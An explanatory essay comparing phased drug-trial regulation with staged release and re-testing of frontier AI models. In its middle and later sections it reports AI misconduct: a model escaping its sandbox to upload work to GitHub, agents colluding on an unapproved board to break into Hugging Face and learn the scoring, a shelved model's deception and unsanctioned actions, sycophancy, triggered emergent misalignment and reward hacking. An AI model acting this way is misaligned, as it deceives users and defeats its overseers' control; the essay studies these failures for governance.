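# Why phased clinical trial designs struggle with systems that change after approval

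## Drug trial phases and the fixed product they assume

A phased clinical trial program tests a new drug in successively larger groups of people, with a decision before each expansion about whether to proceed. Phases I to III take place before a regulator allows the drug on the market, and Phase IV takes place after. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its counterparts elsewhere have licensed drugs on this basis for decades. Since 2023, some lawmakers, companies and researchers have proposed similar licensing for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, though Carpenter and Ezell (2024) found in *An FDA for AI?* that the comparison had relied mostly on vague metaphor.

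One difficulty is defining what the regulator would be licensing. A tablet that the FDA approves this year will contain the same dose of the same compound next year, so its trial results will still apply, and a maker who wants to alter it has to follow rules for doing so. A frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability at the time, can stay on sale under one name while its developer alters what customers get. An update is any change the developer makes to a released model or the system around it, including changes to its weights (the numbers it learned in training), instructions, tools and safeguards. After an update, earlier test results may describe a version of the model that nobody uses any more.

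### The four phases

Human trials start only after laboratory and animal work. Researchers use the animal studies to find which organs the drug damages at high doses and the margin between a harmful dose and a safe one, according to *Guidelines for Phase I clinical trials* (2018) from the ABPI, the British drug industry's association. In the United States the sponsor, usually the company developing the drug, then files an Investigational New Drug application, which the FDA has 30 days to review. The agency can impose a clinical hold if, for example, participants would face unreasonable risk. Holds are rare, and more often the agency sends comments on the design.

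Typical figures for what follows come from FDA's *Step 3*, the agency's public guide to clinical research.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main question | Share of drugs moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and with what acute side effects? | About 70% |
| II | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Are there signs that it works, and what are the side effects? | About 33% |
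| III | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific population? | 25–30% |
| IV | Several thousand patients | Varies | What appears in wider use, after approval? | – |

Multiplying those shares shows that only six or seven of every 100 drugs entering Phase I get through Phase III. Phase II trials are still too small to show whether a drug is beneficial. They mainly help researchers decide what to measure in Phase III, which also supplies most of the safety data. Between phases, the sponsor decides whether the results justify a larger and more expensive study, and it can ask the FDA for advice, particularly after Phase II. In practice, the sequence is less strict than the table suggests. ABPI notes that phases often overlap, and adaptive designs loosen the sequence further by allowing prespecified changes based on a trial's accumulating data.

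The amount of evidence needed at the last step has been changing. Under the FDA's guide, a drug still needs adequate data from two large controlled trials. Since 1997, however, the law has let the agency accept a single adequate and well-controlled study with supporting evidence, such as animal models or data from a related condition. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, cataloged 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. Two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), then presented the single trial as the norm in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*. Makary has since left the agency, and in July 2026 RAPS reported, in *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, that the acting commissioner had denied official status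 to certain policies that appeared only in journals. The two articles in question covered other matters, so the status of the one-trial default is not entirely clear.

### TGN1412 and the staggered first dose

One trial strongly influenced the modern rules on how quickly to expose the first few people to a new drug. On March 13, 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that directly stimulates the immune system's T cells. Preclinical work had detected no toxic effects. Six men received the drug and two a placebo. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by hospital doctors who treated the six, reports that the infusions were 10 minutes apart and that severe headaches began a median of 60 minutes after infusion. On that schedule, the seventh man would have been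 due for his infusion at about the time the first began to feel ill. Within 16 hours, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. All survived, two of them after 8 and 16 days of intensive organ support.

Nobody had broken the protocol. Bird, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that the UK regulator and the ethics committee had permitted the 10-minute interval. The sponsor had foreseen the reaction but presumed it unlikely. According to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*, an expert group that reviewed the case recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to only one person and leaving time for adverse reactions to develop. A European guideline followed, although consultation weakened its requirements on intervals.

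Ten years later, a volunteer died in a French trial of the drug BIA 10-2474. Only the lowest-dose group had a sentinel pair, one person on the drug and one on placebo who were dosed 24 hours before the rest. The man fell ill on the fifth day of daily 50 mg doses. The others in his group still received their sixth dose the next morning, and the five of them on the drug were all hospitalized, one as a precaution. The protocol's guideline was to halt dose increases if four or more of the six people on the drug in a group had severe drug-related events of the same kind.

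The version that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) adopted afterwards, *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, is considerably stricter. In every group, the first dose should go to one person, or to one on the drug and one on placebo. The others should wait for a period that depends on how the drug behaves in the body and how uncertain its effects are, and all the data should be reviewed before anyone else receives a dose. In healthy volunteers, dosing stops after one serious reaction that may be due to the drug, or after two severe but non-serious ones in the same group.

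Staged deployment of an AI model works much like a phased drug trial. The developer releases the model to successively larger or less restricted groups of users and decides before each step whether to proceed. In both cases, staggering protects the later groups only if the wait between groups is longer than the harm takes to appear. Harm appeared after about an hour in the TGN1412 trial and after five days of dosing in the BIA 10-2474 trial.

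### What a trial tests

The TGN1412 study was randomized and double-blind, as most Phase III trials are. Randomization assigns the drug randomly, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. Blinding hides the assignment from participants, staff or both, which keeps their expectations from biasing the results.

Suppose a standard treatment cures 60% of patients, and a trial assigns 400 people to it and 400 to a new drug. The null hypothesis, which researchers try to reject, is that the two cure rates are equal. Even if they are, chance will produce some gap between the groups. Statisticians therefore set a threshold in advance, here nearly 7 percentage points, that the gap would exceed in only 5% of such trials if the treatments were equal. Rejecting a true null hypothesis, for example by declaring a useless drug effective, is a Type I error. Power is the chance of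 detecting a real difference. If the new drug truly cures 70%, this trial has a power of about 84%, so it would miss the benefit roughly one time in six.

Some trials aim only to show that a new drug, perhaps a cheaper or more convenient one, is not much worse than the old one. Investigators choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance the test will accept. The null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least that margin. Suppose the margin is 10 percentage points, and the new drug cures 59% of patients while the old one cures 60%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences compatible with the data, runs from about 8 points worse to 6 points better. The whole interval lies within the margin, so the new drug passes, although it could really be several points worse. With a margin of 5 points, it would fail on the same data.

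The same test suits a new version of medical software. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) proposes a framework in which the null hypothesis is that the new version is not an acceptable replacement for the old one, and the maker needs enough data to reject it.

### Approval, labels and later changes

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a regulator's combined power to make a firm test its product and to use the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. Approval covers an intended use, the purpose for which the product is authorized and labeled. The label also states the dose and warnings.

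Medical devices reach the US market by three main routes, depending on their risk and novelty. Under a 510(k) notification, the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, usually without a clinical trial. De Novo classification is for a new type of device that has low or moderate risk and no existing equivalent, and later makers can cite that device in their own 510(k) notifications. Premarket approval (PMA) covers the highest-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators, and normally requires clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness. ContaCT, a program that flags suspected blockages of large blood vessels on brain scans, was authorized through De Novo in 2018. In its maker's evaluation, it caught 87% of the blockages and correctly identified 89% of the scans without one.

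Feng and colleagues observe that ContaCT's maker might well want to train it on more images. Historically, the FDA approved only locked algorithms, which give the same output for the same input until the maker releases a new version. Further updates needed a separate review.

Drug makers face a graded version of the same rule. A change with substantial potential to affect the drug, such as a different formulation, needs FDA approval before the altered product ships. The maker notifies the agency of a moderate change, often 30 days before shipping, and lists a minor one in its annual report. When a formulation changes substantially, the maker may also have to show bioequivalence, typically by giving both versions to a few dozen volunteers and comparing drug levels in their blood. The 90% confidence interval for the ratio of those levels must fall between 80% and 125%. Few makers do this often.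 Feng and colleagues say that updating a drug or a traditional device is logistically difficult, whereas updating software is fast and easy.

### The assumptions behind the step from trial to market

A trial records what happened to certain people who took a certain product for a certain time. Applying that result to everyone who later uses the product requires six assumptions, several of which already fail in medicine from time to time.

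1. The product stays the same. This is what allows researchers to pool the experience of hundreds of patients as evidence about one thing. If the drug in the example above had changed halfway through, and each version needed its own verdict, each would have 200 patients per group and the power would drop from 84% to about 55%. With four versions it would be near 32%. Drugs do change occasionally, with consequences. In 1998 the maker of Eprex, an anemia drug, replaced one of its stabilizers, and over the next few years more patients developed a rare immune reaction that shut down their production of red blood cells. Specialists still disagree about the mechanism.

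2. Its use is stated. The trial measures benefit and harm for one purpose, and the label restricts the maker's claims to that purpose. Doctors can nonetheless prescribe off-label, for a purpose, patient group or dose that the label does not cover.

3. Participants resemble later users. This one fails routinely. Every protocol has selection criteria, and these often exclude people who are frail, pregnant or taking several other medicines, many of whom will take the drug once it is on sale. The men who received TGN1412 had a median age of 29.5 and no notable medical history.

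4. One participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. For a blood pressure tablet this is close to true. A vaccine also protects the unvaccinated neighbors of the people who receive it, and heavy use of an antibiotic breeds resistant bacteria that infect others, so a comparison of treated and untreated individuals misses part of the effect.

5. The product does not react to being tested. A molecule cannot tell a trial from a pharmacy. The people around it can, which is why trials use blinding, and some products change the very thing they measure. Feng and colleagues give the example of a blood test for early cancer, whose results would alter what patients and doctors do next and so might make the true answer impossible to observe.

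6. Serious harms show within the follow-up, or are rare enough to be caught later. Phase III lasts one to four years. The cancers that diethylstilbestrol, a hormone given to pregnant women, caused in their daughters came to light when the daughters were in their teens and twenties. Catching harms later also depends on somebody looking. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further research five years on.

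Medicine copes with these failures partly because they tend to come one at a time, in a product that is otherwise well understood. With frontier models, several of the assumptions become doubtful at once. Carpenter and Ezell first point out that actors all along the distribution chain can modify a model and change its risks. The developer or someone else can fine-tune the model by training it further on new data, or can alter the software built around it. Either change makes it hard to say when a new product exists, or whether an incident with one version is evidence about another. They also note that training might encourage advanced models to behave well in tests and differently in use, which no drug does, and that the risks may be contagious, unlike most drug side effects.

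For Carpenter and Ezell, perhaps the most important problem is how little anyone knows about which harms to look for. Drug regulators have measured liver damage for decades and have probability models for it. Catastrophic harm from AI has no well-established indicators, and much of it has never occurred. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation of AI may not exist yet, not that such regulation is impossible. The conditions for drug approval also took decades to develop. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let the US government inspect products and remove them from sale, but review before marketing began only in the 1930s, and makers did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962.

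## How frontier models are released in stages and what triggers new testing

No regulator in the United States or the European Union licenses frontier models the way the FDA licenses drugs, and people disagree about whether one should. Even so, developers now release their models in stages, and several have published rules on when they will test them again.

Staged release goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote fairly convincing text. OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions at first because it feared misuse, such as mass-produced fake news. It released two larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Because OpenAI published the weights, it could not reverse any of these releases. Most leading US developers now keep the weights of their best models on their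 own computers and let customers use the models over the internet, so they can widen or narrow access after release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's safeguards into three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), which the table divides further. The stages often overlap, and outside testers may start while employees are already using the model.

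| Stage | Who or what faces the risk | What the developer can learn | Who decides | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before any use | Research computers and anything the model can reach from them | Dangerous abilities, deception | Research and safety staff | Yes, except for damage already done |
| Internal use | Employees, company code and servers | Behavior on long, real tasks | The developer | Access yes, the model's past work not always |
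| Outside testers | A few evaluation groups and government institutes | Whether others find dangers or weak safeguards that it missed | The developer, which picks the testers | Yes |
| Selected users | Vetted organizations | Usefulness, attempts at misuse | The developer, sometimes after government access | Yes |
| General release | Anyone with an account, and the people their use affects | Misuse and failures at scale | The developer's leadership | Partly |
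| Release of weights | Anyone, since copies spread freely | Very little after release | The developer's leadership | No |

### Testing before use, and internal use

A developer first tests a new model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from other systems. The tests cover dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and tendencies such as deceiving users. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the results can put a model above a High or a Critical threshold in each risk area the company tracks. A model above the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one above the Critical threshold also needs them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

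Next, employees begin to use the model for their own work, often with access to valuable code and systems. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objects to treating this stage as safe. It points out that employees could misuse a powerful model, that the model might act against its developer's wishes, and that thieves could steal the stored weights. All three can happen before tests that are timed for the public launch.

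In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had given employees limited access to a model built to work on its own for long periods, and that the model then failed in ways earlier tests had missed. On one task, the model spent about an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and used it to upload its work to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had tried less persistently and given up. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and then restored limited access. It also concluded that approving or blocking single actions was no longer enough, because each action might look harmless even when the whole series did not.

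Limited internal use of this kind serves much the same purpose as a Phase I trial. But the people at risk in a Phase I trial have volunteered, whereas in this case the model reached a website outside the company.

### Outside testers, selected users and the public

Outside testers usually get weeks to evaluate a frontier model before its release, whereas Phase III trials last years. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen compiled the access periods that developers had documented and found that the longest among recent models was apparently for GPT-5 in 2025. METR received access on July 10, worked actively for three weeks, and shared preliminary results on August 1. The model was released on August 7, four weeks (20 business days) after METR received access. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days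 as appropriate for most evaluations, so even the GPT-5 period only just meets it.

Outside testers may also be evaluating an earlier version of the model. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google gave outside groups "black-box" access to a February 2024 snapshot, so they could send requests and read the replies but not inspect the model's workings. If a developer keeps training the model after taking the snapshot, the test results apply to a slightly different model from the one customers receive.

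Some developers next release the model to selected users. In 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a restricted set of organizations. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* put the delay in public release at four months so far. According to the same piece, the US government used export controls to delay the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Fable, so the developer does not always decide when to release a model.

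After general release, a developer that hosts its own model can still withdraw it or restore an older version, but this does not undo the code customers have already written with it or the advice they have already followed. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model, and anyone can fine-tune it to remove its safeguards. Developers therefore have to test what other people could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version stayed below the High threshold. Drug trials have no real equivalent, since a sponsor does not have to study every compound that a buyer might make from its tablets.

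### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Testing can itself cause harm, as cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI showed in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face.

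METR investigated and published its findings in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, which are copies of a model working on tasks by themselves, but about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation was scored.

This breaks two assumptions of a drug trial, that participants do not affect one another and that the product does not react to being tested. In July the supposedly separate subjects were cooperating, apparently to learn about the test.

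The test design also posed a dilemma, because a developer that leaves the safeguards on measures only what they let through, but one that removes them has to contain a more dangerous system than any customer will use. OpenAI later said, in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. This claim rests on the company's own retrospective tests, but if it is correct, the evaluation was riskier than the product. Toxicologists face a milder version of the problem when they give animals doses that no patient will receive, since the animals do not escape and cause harm elsewhere.

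OpenAI then stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It let each kind of work resume only after a review. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for results, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

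Before the incident, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use and the largest training runs, so some runs in which models used tools went unmonitored. Under the new system, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The EMA's stopping rule for trials in healthy volunteers likewise places the burden of proof on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors.

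### GPT-6 Astra and the version OpenAI shelved

Astra prompted much of this caution. On August 7, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that it had, reporting that with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, and the rating called for stronger safeguards during development and before release.

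OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations in a program called Daybreak Access got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days." Only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest cybersecurity functions. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction would also block some legitimate efforts by agencies and businesses to find and fix their own weaknesses.

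OpenAI therefore staged the release both by who had access and by which functions they could use. A few days between groups is enough to find crashes, crude misuse and safeguards that fail immediately, but not an attack that someone spends a month preparing. Restricting functions protects for longer, because OpenAI can keep the restriction in place after everyone has the rest of the model.

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, says it was more prone to deception than earlier models.

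A regulator who judged by the version number might have treated the change from 6 to 6.1 as minor and relied on the existing results for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tested the new version and found it worse in a way that matters for safety. Jackson credits the company for deciding not to release it but argues that a private company should not make that decision. With the same tests and the same standard, OpenAI could have released the model if its leadership had weighed the commercial cost differently, and no regulator had a duty to approve either choice.

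On the day of that announcement, OpenAI also proposed moving the decision point earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make one as rigorous for AI.

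### What developers re-test after an update

The first frameworks set numerical triggers for new testing based on effective compute, which is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to evaluating its models after every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's 2023 framework used a twofold increase. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework used a sixfold increase and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

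These numbers were hard to work with in practice. Anthropic (2026) reports in its policy history that it finished one round of evaluations in 2024 three days late because its teams wanted more time to draw out the model's abilities. It then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that it could not confidently predict how much more capable a model would become before the next test. A trigger based on scaling needs that prediction to leave a safe buffer.

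Since then, all three companies have moved to triggers that depend on judgment. Anthropic's current rules come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and the company said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. The Google DeepMind column is based on that company's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

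| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public model "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analyzed, or an internal model with significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A new frontier model, a change in how it offers a model that makes earlier reports inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | A later version with meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance |
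| Interval | A Risk Report every 3 to 6 months, plus an analysis within 30 days of identifying such an internal model | None fixed | None fixed |
| Who judges | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The company's own governance bodies |

In each case, the company that made the update also judges whether it resembles the old version. In practice, the company bases that judgment on quick tests and runs thorough ones only if the quick tests show a difference, so a change they cannot detect will not trigger thorough testing.

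The triggers are also based mostly on capability. Anthropic's trigger for public models depends on how capable the new model is, so, read literally, it would not cover a version that was no more capable but considerably more deceptive, which is roughly the complaint against GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic could still detect such a version in its ordinary tests before release, and its trigger for internal models does refer to misalignment, meaning behavior at odds with what the developer intends. OpenAI found the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra through alignment tests, which measure this kind of behavior.

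Anthropic's rule compares a new model with models whose risks the company has already analyzed in public, rather than with the previous version. If Anthropic made five small updates without a new analysis, it would compare the fifth with the analyzed model, so the comparison would include the gains from all five. A rule that compared each version only with its predecessor could allow all five updates without requiring a new analysis.

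The Risk Reports resemble a drug maker's periodic safety reports more than a trial. Anthropic does not publish one with each release, and it expects to analyze similar models together. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the report. Outside review is mandatory only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and has been significantly redacted by Anthropic. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls that capability threshold a very high bar. The Trust can also request an outside review.

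The rules change often. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and July 8, 2026. It publishes the changes each time, and the board must approve them, but a model released in March and another released in July fell under different versions. Trial sponsors also amend their protocols, but they normally set the criteria for success before they see the results.

### Legal triggers in December 2026

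California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

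Each large developer must explain in its published framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, as the law sets no threshold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this as the law's general design, in which companies devise their own risk practices and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies gain powers to check it. In drug regulation, by contrast, the FDA decides which changes need its prior approval.

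SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments to bring it closer to SB 53. As of December 2026, it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. These state laws also require developers to report serious incidents.

The European rules are more specific about updates. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which they can show they meet by following the voluntary code of practice of July 2025. Under the code, a provider of a model with systemic risk gives the EU's AI Office a report on why that risk is acceptable. The provider must update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the provider makes such a change deliberately,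 it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model has not changed.

A provider can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The provider must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk and know of no difference in design or safeguards that would foreseeably increase existing risks. The model must also score no higher than the earlier one on relevant tests of dangerous capabilities, within a negligible margin of error.

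This is nearly a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, but a small test can miss real differences. If both versions answer 500 questions, each has a true accuracy of 50%, and their errors are independent, chance alone could produce a gap of about 6 percentage points in either direction. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 19,000 questions. If providers read "negligible" as any gap they cannot distinguish from chance, a smaller test is easier to pass because it detects less. In a proper non-inferiority trial, by contrast, the new product fails when there are few participants because the confidence interval is wide.

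Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the threshold would be 10<sup>25</sup>, which is also the amount at which the AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold. It is a reasonable way to decide who has built a new model, but a poor measure of danger, because fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can use a tiny fraction of that computation.

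Companies that operate in both California and the EU have to reconcile these requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match its practices to SB 53 and the EU code. OpenAI explains there that the new framework depends on the legal compute thresholds, unlike its Preparedness Framework, and that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. An update could therefore count as significant under one and not the other.

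Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary federal review that covers only cyber capabilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the process. National security agencies build a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models." The government then asks participating developers for access to these models for up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. In late July, Hess reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) that the details were close to final but that it was still unclear whether the review was truly voluntary.

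Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot tell whether an update to a covered model would start another 30-day period. The Federation mainly objects that the same official sets and applies the standard, with nobody outside to catch errors. It recommends using federally funded research centers as assessors, since they do not depend on money from developers, and publishing the criteria for trusted partners. The FDA also sets and applies its own standards, but its rules on which changes need a new submission are public, so a drug maker can read them before making a change.

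### A waiting period before internal use

The federal review delays a model's release to outsiders but lets the developer use it in the meantime. AI Futures Notes argues that delaying public release is unwise unless development and internal use are delayed too. Otherwise, a company could spend those weeks or months using its strongest model to build the next one, while outside researchers could study neither.

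One remedy would be a fixed waiting period before internal use as well. Its main advantage is that an auditor can confirm that 30 days have passed much more easily than that a company has correctly judged whether a model is "significantly more capable". A wait would also guarantee outside testers a period of access and reduce the pressure to finish evaluations before a launch.

The comparison with medicine is weaker than it seems, though. Waiting between the first volunteer's dose and the second's is informative because the drug is acting in the first volunteer's body the whole time. A model that sits on a server does nothing, so waiting produces evidence only if people run tests in the meantime. Those tests carry risks, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Some failures appear only in real work, like the upload to GitHub that OpenAI found during limited internal use, so banning internal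 use would delay their discovery. Very limited use under close monitoring may reveal more than an equally long period with no use.

Another objection to a waiting period is that if careful developers pause and others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic gives this as the reason it no longer promises to meet its own recommended safety standards even if other developers do not. Avoiding this problem would require a waiting period that binds every company, and a regulator with the power to inspect their internal computers.

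The hardest part may be deciding when a waiting period starts. Training produces a long series of slightly different versions, and employees may want to use several of them. If every new version restarted a 30-day wait, a company that produced one each week could never use its latest model. Restarting the wait only after significant changes would require someone to judge which changes were significant, so the rule would no longer be as simple as a fixed date. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 relied partly on conditions instead. The company resumed each kind of research once it met the new security requirements, and kept its largest training run on hold while smaller runs tested its safeguards.

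## How frontier models change after release

A rule that requires new tests after a significant change works only if somebody notices the change. Once a frontier model is released, its developer can update it, and customers or anyone with the weights can fine-tune it. Even with the same weights, it can behave differently when someone gives it new instructions or tools, or when it starts working alongside other models. Only the developer's own updates have to go through the developer's release process.

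### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had released five major updates to it in less than a year. For each update, OpenAI tests many small training changes separately and then combines them. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users.

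The update of April 24 and 25 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

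Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, including those of behavior. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy that it could compare with their impression. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

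The A/B test was weak evidence because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. A drug trial would have a similar flaw if it judged a pleasant but useless drug by asking patients whether they enjoyed taking it. The test also measured immediate reactions. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

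OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and other early signals had made the problem clear. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so the update could reach far more people in a weekend than any Phase III trial does in years.

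OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it in advance. The update made the model more agreeable rather than more capable, so a capability trigger would probably have missed it. OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is hard to quantify. It also added tests for sycophancy, which should catch the same fault next time but may miss others.

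### Fine-tuning by other people

Fine-tuning can change much more than the skill it is meant to teach. In *Emergent misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. None of the examples concerned ethics or the role of AI. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned model gave them about 20% of the time, including some saying that AI should enslave humans.

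Models in two comparison groups stayed normal. One group was trained on secure code, and the other was trained on the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on computer security. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention to deceive the user seems to have mattered. In another version of the experiment, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. Without the phrase, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.1% of the time, so it would probably have passed an ordinary test.

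Other groups soon reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. They saw rates of up to 40% and found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues got a related result by training models to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks. The damage can be easy to repair once someone detects it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

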